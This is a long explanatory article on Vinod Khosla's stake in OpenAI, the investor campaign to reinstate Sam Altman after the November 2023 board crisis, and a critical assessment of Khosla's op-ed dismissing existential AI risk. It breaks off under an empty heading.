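# Vinod Khosla's response to the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

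## What did Khosla have at stake in OpenAI, and what had he said about its board?

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned five days later. Vinod Khosla's firm had been OpenAI's first venture-capital investor, and he was among the investors who, according to TIME, said publicly that they wanted Altman back. In an op-ed for The Information, *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Khosla blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

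Khosla was 68 at the time and had spent four decades starting and financing technology companies. He co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems in the 1980s, according to TIME, and later founded the venture firm Khosla Ventures. Albergotti (2023), in *Vinod Khosla on how AI will ‘free humanity’*, called him an elder statesman of Silicon Valley. Since about 2011, he had been writing that AI would take over much of doctors' and teachers' work.

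### The 2019 investment

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit to make sure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do everything people can do, would be safe and benefit humanity. The research cost far more than donors were giving. Elon Musk, one of the founders, had pledged $1 billion and then balked. Khosla said Musk wanted a "private fiefdom" and held the team hostage over money. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, told the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper that OpenAI had reached the limit of what a pure nonprofit could raise. In 2019 Altman oversaw the creation of a for-profit subsidiary and looked for investors.

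Khosla Ventures invested $50 million in OpenAI at a $1 billion valuation, according to a March retrospective in Fortune (2026). That implies a 5% stake, the same figure The Information reported in late 2023. Khosla says the investment was twice as large as any other first investment he had made in 40 years. In remarks Fortune (2026) published in April, he recalled that it was the only time he had sent a letter of apology to his limited partners, the outside investors whose money the firm manages. He told them he knew how "foolhardy" the deal looked and was doing it anyway.

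Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, also saw that OpenAI had no business model and no plan for reaching customers, so he invested through his charitable foundation rather than his venture firm, Greylock. He gave this account at the Cerebral Valley AI Summit on 15 November 2023, where the journalist Eric Newcomer interviewed him and then Khosla on stage. Newcomer Pod's *Two Titans on the Future of AI* (2023) is the recording. Hoffman added that he had technically been the first to put money in, so Khosla's claim to be first holds only among venture firms.

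Khosla told the same audience that an investor in a deal like this can lose only the money invested but could get back 100 times as much, so an investor could make 50 such bets, lose 49 and still do all right. If one of 50 $1 bets succeeds, it returns $100, double the total invested. Such bets break even on average if each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of success, so Khosla didn't have to think OpenAI was likely to succeed. He left out the possibility that the technology would work but investors would still lose their money because of a decision by people they couldn't outvote.

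The odds were only part of it. Khosla had long believed that AI would replace essentially all human expertise, and he trusted one man in particular to bring that about. When Newcomer asked how far he had been betting on Altman rather than on the technology, he answered, "It was clearly a bet on Sam." (He went on to praise the rest of the team as well.)

### Who controlled OpenAI

OpenAI's investors had neither votes nor board seats. In an ordinary start-up, shares usually carry votes, and the lead investor in an early round often gets a board seat.

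OpenAI's original nonprofit, a tax-exempt charity with its own board of directors, was at the top of its corporate structure. Below it was a holding company owned by OpenAI's employees and outside investors, including Microsoft and venture firms. The nonprofit still had full governance rights over the holding company, according to a late-2022 chart of the structure that Fortune (2023) reviewed. The investors had a claim on profits, which the capped-profit subsidiary would pay them up to a ceiling. For the first investors, that ceiling was 100 times their investment. Everything above the ceiling would go to the nonprofit.

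The directors owed a duty to the nonprofit's mission and no comparable duty to the investors. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post on a Columbia Law School blog, describes OpenAI as a group of entities built to advance a charity's legal purposes. On that reading, the directors could make a decision that caused investors to lose their entire investment, if they honestly believed the mission required it.

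Confino (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that the board could dismiss the chief executive without asking anyone's permission. Microsoft had invested billions, but it had no more say in that decision than Khosla did. Altman had no protection of his own. He had taken no shares when he became chief executive of the for-profit company, and some investors had declined to invest for that reason, according to Albergotti (2023) in *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board*.

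During 2023 the board shrank from nine members to six. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* lists the six. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president, worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University think tank; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. The four directors other than Altman and Brockman, just enough for a majority, removed Altman.

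Toner and McCauley had both worked in the effective altruism (EA) movement, whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out where a given amount of money or effort will do the most good. Some focus on global health. Others give priority to existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or that its prospects collapse for good, and they count AI that escapes human control among the possible causes. Khosla thought AI escaping human control was about as likely as an asteroid strike. Sources disagree on how many of the six directors belonged to the movement. Platformer names Toner and McCauley, but according to a Semafor article quoted in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, three directors had "deep ties" to it. Neither two nor three votes would be enough for a six-member board to dismiss its chief executive.

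OpenAI replaced this structure in October 2025, when its for-profit side became a public-benefit corporation (a company with a public purpose written into its charter) and accepted 20 requirements meant to hold it to the original mission. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* describes these requirements in detail.

### What the stake was worth

The cap limited what Khosla Ventures could make on its first investment to 100 times the $50 million it put in, or $5 billion. Khosla quoted that figure at the summit.

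The stake's value in November 2023 is harder to estimate. OpenAI was then negotiating a tender offer, in which outside investors buy shares from employees or earlier holders at a set price, that would value the company at $86 billion. Five per cent of that is $4.3 billion, or 86 times the original investment. The true figure was lower, because OpenAI had brought in new investors since 2019, and each round diluted earlier stakes. If dilution had halved the stake, for illustration, it would have been worth $2.15 billion. A claim on capped profits also differs from an ordinary share, so a percentage of the company's valuation is a rough guide at best. Mathews (2023), in *Vinod Khosla details how much his venture firm had on the line*, puts the value at "billions of dollars", which is probably as precise as one can be.

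Even so, by these rough numbers, the bet had changed greatly since 2019. Khosla had risked $50 million for a chance at $5 billion. By November 2023, ignoring dilution, his firm had $4.3 billion to lose and at most another $700 million to gain before it hit the cap. A diluted stake worth $2.15 billion could still have gained $2.85 billion. The technology had also been shown to work by then, so more of the remaining risk came from how people ran the company.

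Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless Altman came back, and Mathews judged that the venture investors' shares could easily have become worthless if he hadn't. Microsoft was in a better position because it had rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property and, as Albergotti reported, could have kept running the existing models on its own servers. The venture firms had only a claim on OpenAI's future profits, and the company might soon have had no employees left to earn them.

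Khosla had a second financial interest. His firm had almost finished raising a new $3 billion fund, as he confirmed at the summit, and Newcomer Pod said the firm's early stake in OpenAI had helped it raise the money. A collapse at OpenAI would have ruined the firm's best selling point just as investors were committing to the fund.

Khosla did disclose his main interest. The op-ed's first sentence identifies him as OpenAI's first venture investor, and the author note repeats that Khosla Ventures had invested in the company.

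### What Khosla said before and after

At the summit, two days before the board removed Altman, Newcomer asked Khosla whether OpenAI's nonprofit structure had worried him. Khosla said that people get "hung up on structure", which he thought was the wrong way to look at a company that is trying to change the world. He remembered little negotiation with Altman over the terms. When Newcomer raised the limit on profits, Khosla said that it followed from the parent being a nonprofit and that he was fine with it. A few minutes earlier he had mentioned that his wife's AI tutoring project was also a nonprofit, and that he did not much care which form such things took.

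That evening The Information ran a short report headlined "Early OpenAI Backer Khosla Defends Startup's Complex Structure". The headline is fair, but the defence was mostly about money. In that exchange neither man mentioned the directors or who had the power to dismiss Altman. Khosla treated the structure as one of the terms of the deal, a cap on his returns that he could easily accept. The remark does not show that he approved of the nonprofit board, and there is little sign in it that he had thought about the board at all.

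He was not alone. On 10 November Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, had cited OpenAI's nonprofit status as a reason to trust its technology over that of Meta, which one man controlled. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* opens with his remark. Some investors, however, had declined to invest because Altman held no shares, so people who looked for the weakness could see it.

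The journalist David Kirkpatrick interviewed Khosla in the middle of the crisis for a profile, *Vinod Khosla Can See the Future. It Just Got Hazy for a Minute*, which The Information published at the start of December. In the passage that Mathews quotes, Khosla said he had realised that he made a mistake in 2019, when his firm invested without discussing or considering that the nonprofit board, not Altman, really oversaw the business. He said he "probably should have worried about it" but didn't, because he was close enough to Altman to assume that nothing like this could happen.

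On the day the profile came out, Khosla told an audience at a start-up competition in San Francisco that OpenAI had been "almost impossible to diligence", meaning that its unusual governance made it very hard for an investor to carry out the usual checks. This is slightly at odds with his admission to Kirkpatrick that he hadn't considered the board's role, since he must have noticed the structure to find it so hard to check. He probably saw in 2019 that the arrangement was odd but invested anyway because he had confidence in Altman.

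Khosla's confidence in Altman was not enough, because the board could remove Altman at any time, however reliable he was. Altman could not promise an investor that he would keep his job.

Kirkpatrick spoke to Khosla during the crisis, so the admission and the op-ed date from the same few weeks. Khosla blamed himself in the profile for overlooking the directors' power, while his op-ed criticized how they used it. Both criticisms could be right, since an investor can neglect a risk that other people's bad judgement then brings about. But the admission limits his complaint, because whatever the directors' reasons for dismissing Altman, they used a power that the terms Khosla accepted in 2019 had left them.

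## How did Khosla and the other investors try to bring Altman back?

OpenAI's board removed Altman at about noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November. The directors had not warned the investors, and even Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion, heard only moments before the announcement. None of the investors could vote to overturn the decision, so they had to get the directors to reverse it.

Josh Kushner's venture firm, Thrive Capital, was about to lead a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Within hours of Altman's firing, it put its money on hold and suggested that the deal would go through only if he returned. "We just immediately went to war," Kushner said later. Hoffman, an OpenAI investor who also sat on Microsoft's board, phoned around to find out whether Altman had committed a clear offence, such as embezzlement, but found nothing.

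### Saturday 18 November

Khosla posted his support for Altman on X within a day and a half of Altman's removal. In the posts, quoted by NDTV, he called Altman "a once-in-a-generation CEO" and said it was an honour to work alongside him "wherever he is". He also wrote that Khosla Ventures wanted Altman back at OpenAI but "will back him in whatever he does next".

Indian newspapers dated these posts to Sunday 19 November. But the news agency report in Lokmat Times, *Sam Altman is once in a generation CEO, will back him* (2023), is time-stamped 12:10 p.m. in India, which was 10:40 on Saturday night in California. Khosla had therefore posted by then. Fortune later called him one of the first to demand that OpenAI rehire Altman.

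Khosla's promise to back Altman anywhere put pressure on the board because it offered money for a rival company. Most of OpenAI's researchers might have stayed under a new chief executive if Altman had nowhere to go, but with backers he could hire them away and leave the directors with few staff. The promise was believable even though a rival would hurt Khosla's stake in OpenAI. If the staff were going to leave anyway, that stake would be worth little, and a share of the new company would be his best chance of making up the loss.

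Altman probably could have made this threat without Khosla's money. Alfred Lin, a partner at Sequoia Capital, was also interested in funding a new venture, and reporters were already writing that Altman had begun meeting investors.

Other investors were working on a plan that afternoon, mostly through anonymous briefings. *Altman firing retaliation incoming?*, a forum post, reproduces reports that The Verge, Forbes and The Wall Street Journal published within 45 minutes of one another. Forbes's sources described a plan to make the board's position untenable: senior researchers would revolt, Microsoft would withhold computing credits, and investors might sue. If that took too long, Altman and Brockman would raise money for a new start-up, which one source called "Newco". The Journal reported that Microsoft and Thrive, OpenAI's second-largest shareholder, were helping to organise the effort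 and that other investors supported it. Thrive was the only venture firm the paper named.

One commenter under the forum post suspected that the investors had leaked the plan to persuade employees that a strong coalition already existed. Another replied that Altman had been chief executive until the day before, so it would be surprising if most of the staff and investors didn't support him. Both could be true. Employees deciding whether to resign need some assurance that their colleagues will do the same and that somebody will pay them afterwards, and Khosla's public promise helped reassure them about pay.

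The Information reported that two more venture firms were involved that day. Tiger Global had joined an investor group pressing the board to reinstate Altman. Sequoia was talking to Altman about what to do next, including possibly returning, and was encouraging Microsoft's executives to help arrange his return.

The campaign seemed to work for a few hours. According to a Verge report cited by Fortune (2023), the directors agreed "in principle" to resign and restore Altman, but then wavered and missed a 5 p.m. deadline.

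### Sunday 19 November

By Sunday the investors were planning for a new board as well as for Altman's return. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return*, reported that Microsoft, Thrive, Tiger Global and others were reviewing possible replacements for the directors, including Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Altman had told investors that he would not come back without a new board.

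Altman went to OpenAI's offices that day to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. The talks failed. The directors had been offering Altman's job to other executives, and on Sunday evening they appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. He replaced Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had been interim chief executive for two days.

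Just before midnight, Nadella announced that Microsoft was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group. Khosla had promised to back whatever Altman did next, but an outside investor can't buy a stake in a department of Microsoft. *OpenAI's investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back* (Beltran, 2023) named Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Thrive as the obvious losers, since they might have funded a new company but could do nothing if Altman stayed at Microsoft. The option of backing a new venture had lasted a little over a day, and Altman's return to OpenAI was now the only outcome that would protect Khosla's investment.

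### Monday 20 November, and the talk of a lawsuit

On Monday about 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, probably for Microsoft, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, also signed it and publicly apologised for his part in the removal.

Khosla spoke to Bloomberg the same day. He thought Adam D'Angelo, the Quora co-founder on the board, was unlikely to give way. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman*, he predicted "a smooth path" if D'Angelo followed Sutskever's example, and otherwise "a multi-month legal battle". With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so it would have split two against two if D'Angelo had changed sides. That would not have been enough to reinstate Altman, but Toner and McCauley could no longer have outvoted the other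 two members.

Khosla's remark about a legal battle is the closest any of these reports comes to linking him with a lawsuit. He predicted one but didn't say that his firm would bring it or help pay for it. In the same Bloomberg article, unnamed sources said Khosla Ventures was among the firms trying to secure their investments by bringing Altman back. The article attributed the idea of suing only to "some investors".

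Other reports are just as vague about who might sue. Two sources with direct knowledge told Fortune that some venture firms were exploring legal action against the directors, and one of them thought several firms would contribute. The article mentions Khosla Ventures only as one of the firms whose investments were now in doubt. Fox Business' *OpenAI investors consider suing board after Altman's ouster* relays a Reuters report that also relied on unnamed investors. DT Next's *Sam Altman is once in a generation CEO, will back him* reports, directly under a headline about Khosla's post, that "key venture capital backers" were considering a lawsuit. That placement could easily lead a reader to think Khosla was one of them, but the article doesn't say so. His firm could plausibly have discussed a suit, given how much it stood to lose, but no source, named or unnamed, says that it did.

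Khosla's op-ed blaming the directors also came out on Monday, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of AI*, so he was criticising the board in print while his firm was still trying to reverse the board's decision.

### What put pressure on the board

A lawsuit was probably the investors' weakest threat. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, and Fortune's sources could not say what the suit would accuse them of. Most of the venture firms had bought in through a share sale in April 2023, on terms that gave them a cut of the profits but no control. Khosla's own estimate shows that timing was another difficulty, because a case that took months would not have helped investors in a company whose staff were threatening to leave within days. A suit could still have worried the directors, who might have had to pay for lawyers or damages themselves. Forbes's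 sources had counted on it only in combination with other threats.

The tender offer mattered more. Employees were counting on it to turn their shares into cash, and Thrive had not yet wired the money. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who published a biography of Altman in 2025, told the technology podcast network TWiT that "the employees were looking at millions of dollars each" and expected their shares to be worthless if he left. Thrive made the purchase depend on Altman's return, which gave employees a financial reason to demand it. Early investors had money at risk too, because a possible second tender, in which they could have sold some of their own shares, was also in doubt.

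The employees had motives besides money. Many were loyal to Altman, and colleagues called and messaged some who hesitated, pleading with them to sign. It's impossible to say how many would have signed without the tender.

Microsoft then made it much safer for OpenAI employees to threaten to resign by offering jobs to any who wanted to leave and saying it would match their pay. Until then, an employee who quit would have been relying on a start-up that didn't yet exist, perhaps one backed by Khosla. Microsoft could also have hurt OpenAI without hiring anyone, because it supplied the company's computing power and had so far handed over only a fraction of the money it had promised.

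The employees' letter combined these pressures. The directors could survive criticism from investors, but they couldn't pursue OpenAI's mission without the people who built its models. Toner later described the options as reinstating Altman or watching the company fall apart. Sutskever said in a court deposition that he had come to think OpenAI "would be destroyed" if Altman didn't return. Neither of them mentioned a lawsuit.

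Microsoft's offer could have made the venture firms' shares worthless, but it also made the threat in the letter believable, which did more to save their investments than anything the firms did themselves.

### How much did the venture investors contribute?

Thrive's part is the easiest to establish, because its decision about the tender offer affected nearly every OpenAI employee. Sequoia and Tiger Global lobbied in private, and their effect is hard to measure. Khosla's public support came early and had some influence, since he was a well-known investor who spoke on the record while most others spoke anonymously. But Altman would very probably have returned without him, because he had other possible backers and Microsoft's job offer soon made Khosla's promise of money unnecessary.

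Later accounts of the crisis fit this estimate. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, attributes the board's reversal to pressure from inside the company. At one meeting, Murati and other executives told the directors they would quit unless the board explained Altman's removal or resigned within 30 minutes. The employees' letter followed. The summary does not name Khosla or any other venture investor.

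The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of Altman covers investors in more detail but doesn't mention Khosla. It describes Kushner's decision to suspend the tender, Hoffman's phone calls and Nadella's close coordination with Altman by text message. It also describes what Altman called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his San Francisco house, where he took advice from the investor Ron Conway, the Airbnb co-founder Brian Chesky and the communications consultant Chris Lehane. Khosla could have helped privately without being part of this group, but his absence from such a long account of Altman's allies makes it hard to argue that he was central to the campaign.

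In *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins that went to trial in spring 2026, Khosla is not known to have testified about the five days. He discussed the background to the case in a press interview that March, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *He wanted to be CEO*, presents his remarks as an account of Musk's earlier attempt to take control. Khosla has said little about his own dealings during the crisis. When Mathews asked him on 1 December 2023 whether he had learned anything new about why Altman was removed, he answered, "I can't talk about it."

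### The settlement of 21 and 22 November

By Tuesday the two sides were negotiating seriously. The technology journalist Kara Swisher posted early that afternoon that D'Angelo and Shear were representing the board, while Chesky and Taylor were among those helping Altman. Swisher (2023) added that Microsoft was being kept informed, as Nadella wanted. She did not mention any venture investors taking part in the talks.

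They reached an agreement that night, and Altman was chief executive again on Wednesday 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo, whom Khosla had thought immovable, was the only director who stayed. Taylor joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board.

Taylor's appointment as chair looks like a success for the investors, who had him on their list of possible directors, but it may have happened mainly because Altman wanted him too. Taylor was helping Altman in the negotiations, and Altman had texted Nadella to suggest a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo.

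When OpenAI formally announced the new board on 29 November, Altman (2023) defended D'Angelo against the charge that running Quora, a large OpenAI customer, gave him a conflict of interest. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the board. Thrive was going ahead with the tender.

In return for leaving, the departing directors also insisted on an independent inquiry into the allegations against Altman. He resisted at first, and according to two people he told them that the mere existence of an investigation would make him look guilty, though he denies this. He eventually accepted a review of the events, which the new board took charge of.

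## What did the op-ed argue, and does the argument hold?

Khosla's op-ed appeared in The Information around Monday 20 November 2023, while Altman was still out as CEO. The Information captioned its photograph of him "former CEO of OpenAI". Khosla later dated the piece to "that Thanksgiving weekend" in an interview with Rajvanshi (2024), *Why Vinod Khosla Is All In on AI*, but Altman was back by then, so the earlier date is more likely. The full text is behind a paywall, but anyone can read the first two paragraphs, and Slashdot reprinted several more.

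### What Khosla wrote

Khosla began by writing that the weekend's events bore out his view that the wrong boards can damage companies. Without naming Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, he quoted her job title and said that "fancy titles" like it can give a false sense of understanding how entrepreneurs innovate. He called effective altruism the directors' "religion" and said that by misapplying it they could have delayed AI's enormous benefits, such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child.

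Khosla then argued that the best companies follow the visions of their founders, people like Altman who "put everything on the line". He granted that some founders do harm but thought the good ones more than make up for it. He wrote that large visions are always risky, but that nothing else has ever improved the human condition, and that "academic talk of nonsensical existential risk" could destroy their potential to do so.

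Khosla compared AI to the steam engine to show how much was at stake. Before engines, people had levers and pulleys, which redirect effort but add none, so the work a person could do depended on the food they ate. Engines ran on coal and oil, so output stopped depending on muscle. Khosla expects AI to do the same for thinking. A country's supply of medical advice now depends on how many doctors it has trained, but with AI it would depend on how many computers it can run.

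Khosla ended by ranking dangers. He called the risks of sentient AI destroying the world and of an asteroid hitting the earth "vanishingly small". He rated biological warfare a medium risk. The large risks were a technologically superior China, cyberwar, and AI that manipulates voters, probably starting with the 2024 American elections. Several of these dangers also come from AI, so Khosla did think the technology carried risks, but he worried far more about what people would do with it than about losing control of it.

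### What he already believed

Khosla held most of these views before the crisis. In December 2015, days before OpenAI announced itself, he answered a Quora question about Elon Musk's description of AI as humanity's "biggest existential threat". Fortune (2015) reported that he was more worried about gene editing. He had already invested in one AI company but had no stake in OpenAI, so his doubts about existential risk can't have started as a defence of his OpenAI investment.

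Except for its attack on the board, the op-ed added little to what Khosla had told the Cerebral Valley audience on 15 November 2023, two days before the board removed Sam Altman. He said then that talk of sentient AI was "nonsensical" and came from academics with nothing better to do. In Newcomer Pod's recording, he put the chance of such an AI "going wild" in the next 10 or 15 years at about that of an asteroid strike. He also promised free doctors, tutors and lawyers within ten years and said the United States was in a "techno-economic war" with China.

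Khosla repeated the attack after Altman's return. On 12 December, at Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference in San Francisco, he said that "misinformed" directors had applied "the wrong religion instead of making rational decisions", and that OpenAI was much better off than it had been a month earlier. Robison (2023), in *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk*, also quotes him calling China a risk "orders of magnitude" higher than sentient AI, which was "not worthy of a conversation". He gave the example of China sending thousands of bots to work on individual voters.

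### The case against the board

Khosla assumed that the directors dismissed Altman because of effective altruism. He offers no evidence for this in the public passages, such as a remark by a director or a disputed decision. In its announcement, the board said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. That could have been a cover for worries about AI risk, but Khosla would have needed to show that it was.

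Belief in existential risk did not separate the directors from Altman either. In May 2023, six months before the crisis, he signed a one-sentence public statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If that belief is a religion, the description also applies to Altman, whom Khosla was defending.

The remark about fancy titles fits only Toner, since the other three directors who voted to remove Altman were founders or entrepreneurs. Sutskever's vote also shows a gap in the rule that founders should lead, because he was a founder of OpenAI too, and the rule doesn't settle disputes between founders. Altman had his reputation and years of work at stake, but he had taken no shares in OpenAI, so he hadn't risked everything in the way founders usually do.

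Khosla's trust in founders makes sense for a venture investor, who can tolerate many bad ones if one bet in 50 pays off hugely. But OpenAI's nonprofit board oversaw one company, with a mission that concerned all of humanity. If AI can do catastrophic harm, the possible loss extends beyond investors' money, and good results at 49 other companies wouldn't make up for it.

The directors' legal duty was to that mission, so they could in principle have been right to wreck a company worth $86 billion if it had become dangerous. An ordinary start-up's board would plainly have failed by doing so. The op-ed's opening complaint that the wrong boards damage companies therefore doesn't show whether these directors did their job badly.

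The better half of the op-ed is about OpenAI's mission. Khosla argued that free AI doctors and tutors would benefit humanity, as OpenAI was founded to do, and that by putting them at risk the directors may have harmed the people they were supposed to serve. This also explains why he wrote of a "misapplication" of effective altruism, since a movement devoted to doing the most good ought to care about sick people who can't get a doctor. But the argument works only if the danger from AI is very small.

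The steam engine comparison conveys how large AI's benefits might be, but it doesn't help him there. An engine has no goals, and the fear about advanced AI is that it could pursue goals its makers didn't intend. The fuel that engines burn also causes much of climate change, which Khosla himself told the summit is "a very large risk for the planet". People benefited from engines for more than a century before most of them understood that harm.

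### How small is the risk?

Small asteroids hit the earth often, so Khosla presumably meant one large enough to end civilisation. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000,000 from an asteroid or comet and about 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with human interests. Khosla thinks the two risks are about the same size, but Ord's estimates make the AI risk about 100,000 times larger.

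Some of that gap exists because Khosla and Ord were answering different questions. At the summit Khosla spoke only of the next 10 or 15 years, while Ord's figures cover a century, and the AI risk may come mostly in later decades. But if only a hundredth of Ord's AI risk fell within 15 years, it would still be 1 in 1,000. The asteroid risk over the same period is about 1 in 6.7 million, so AI would be nearly 7,000 times as dangerous. Khosla left the time limit out of the op-ed's ranking, which made his claim stronger and harder to defend.

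Khosla also spoke of "sentient" AI, meaning AI that has feelings or experiences. Ord's estimate doesn't depend on sentience, because a very capable system with the wrong goals could do great damage whether or not it felt anything. Khosla could be right that a sentient, malevolent machine is very unlikely and still be wrong about the risk that worried his opponents.

Ord is one philosopher with close ties to effective altruism, but there is also a broader survey of AI researchers. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023, a month before the op-ed, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. That is half of Ord's figure and 50,000 times his estimate for asteroids. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents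 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. AI has advanced a great deal since the survey, so it may not reflect what researchers think now.

Only about 15% of the invited researchers took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. But a skewed sample alone would not explain a gap of 50,000. Khosla called existential risk an academic preoccupation, and a large share of the academics who study AI did take it seriously.

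Even if he had the probability right, the subject could still deserve discussion. Governments pay for telescopes to look for dangerous asteroids, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid to test whether the impact would change its course. In *Which AI Risks Matter*, Campanella (2024) compares AI risk to a future asteroid strike for the opposite purpose, to argue that people should take AI risk seriously.

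### Guesswork and the cost of delay

Khosla has two good replies. The first is that nobody really knows these probabilities. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact by counting craters and tracking most of the large asteroids that cross the earth's path, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes. *Video Link*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a television interview about an earlier survey, in which nearly half of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome like extinction. One guest, Aza Raskin, compared this to boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it think it has a 10% chance of crashing. But aircraft engineers have crash statistics and test results to go on, while the AI researchers were mostly giving their hunches.

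This is a fair reason to distrust Ord's 1 in 10, but it applies equally to Khosla's figure. If the risk can't be measured, "vanishingly small" is also a guess, and a very confident one. Suppose someone is 99% sure that Khosla is right and gives Ord the other 1%. The combined estimate is 1% of 1 in 10, plus a negligible amount from Khosla's figure, or about 1 in 1,000. That is well below Ord's estimate but still far above Khosla's, and a thousand times the asteroid risk. For Ord's view to add no more than 1 in 1,000,000, that person would have to be 99.999% sure that he is wrong.

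The other reply is that delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If AI medicine could prevent even 5% of those deaths, each year of delay would mean three million more deaths. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, a year's delay would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 2,700.

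At Khosla's level of risk, no delay could pass this test, because the entire risk is much smaller than the required reduction. At Ord's level, the delay would only have to lower the risk from 10% to about 9.96%. At 1 in 1,000, it would have to remove more than a third of the risk, which is a lot to achieve in one year. People who also count future generations will accept longer delays, but many people in the middle of this range could reasonably side with Khosla.

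Hoffman made a related argument on the same stage that November. He had declined to sign the statement on extinction because, he said, pandemics and asteroids are simply bad, whereas AI adds one danger and could help with the others. He judges AI by whether it lowers humanity's total risk. His argument is more careful than Khosla's because it doesn't require the AI risk to be tiny, but it still fails on Ord's numbers. All the other dangers on Ord's list together come to a little less than 1 in 10, so even if AI eliminated every one of them, total risk would be slightly higher than before.

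Removing Altman also might not have delayed AI by much. Google and Anthropic were building similar systems, and by the day of the op-ed most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave for Microsoft, where they could have continued their work. That weakens both Khosla's charge that the directors put free doctors at risk and any argument that they were making the world safer by holding AI back.

Khosla's worry about China partly answers this, because if American companies pause and Chinese ones don't, the United States loses its lead and the world gets little extra safety. The argument is serious, but it is about national policy. To apply it to Altman's removal, Khosla would have to show that China gains when one American company changes its chief executive, and he doesn't try to in the public passages of the op-ed.

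### Khosla's views since, and where the question stands in 2026

Khosla took AI risk more seriously within a year. In September 2024 he published a long essay, *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, in which he called a "sentient, independent, malevolent AI" probably the most significant threat the technology poses and "one we must take seriously". He wanted the federal government to spend more on safety research, and he thought the law should eventually require off switches. He still compared the risk to asteroids and thought losing to China was far more dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with calling malevolent AI the most significant threat. He opposed slowing down and thought treaties were pointless because no country could verify that another was complying.

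He didn't soften towards the directors. In the interview published that same month, he told Rajvanshi that the board's effective altruists were "nuts" and "religious bigots". But he also said that humanity has to manage AI's risks without giving up its benefits, and that national funding for universities should go mainly to safety research. A moderate effective altruist could have agreed with most of that. The remaining dispute was over how much speed to give up for safety, and Khosla would give up very little. In slides for a May 2025 talk, Khosla (2025) proposed to "overfund" safety without stopping progress, and described "doomtalk" as a luxury for Ivy League academics when other people need doctors.

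His statements in 2026 have mostly been about jobs, politics and China. In March he told Fortune that the United States was in a war with China over AI and had to win (*Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be*, 2026). According to Making Sense's summary of his June conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, *When Robots Take Over* (2026), he ranks competition between countries above existential threats as a near-term risk. In July, when Musk predicted that money would stop mattering by 2036, Khosla replied that this would happen "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Khosla linked to his own 2024 essay, so he apparently still stands by it (Lichtenberg, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, 2026).

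His forecast about doctors looks good so far. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which the company's diagnostic system and a group of general physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. It reports that on very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the reported scores were 80% for the system and 47% for the physicians. Cheap, accurate diagnosis would save many lives, so Khosla's argument that delay does harm is stronger than it was in 2023.

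OpenAI's leaders have moved towards the concern that Khosla called nonsensical. In September 2026 Altman agreed with the head of Anthropic on the "need to pace the frontier" (Hindustan Times, *AI 'doomsday' debate*, 2026). On 30 November he and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Altman, the founder whose judgement Khosla wanted OpenAI to trust, now thinks the danger is a good enough reason to hold AI back, though he could hold that view and still think the board was wrong to dismiss him.

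## How was Khosla's account received, and did later evidence support it?

Most published comment on the crisis was about Altman, Microsoft and the board, and little of it responded to Khosla. His op-ed opened by mocking Toner's job title, but she doesn't seem to have replied to him publicly.

### Replies to Khosla

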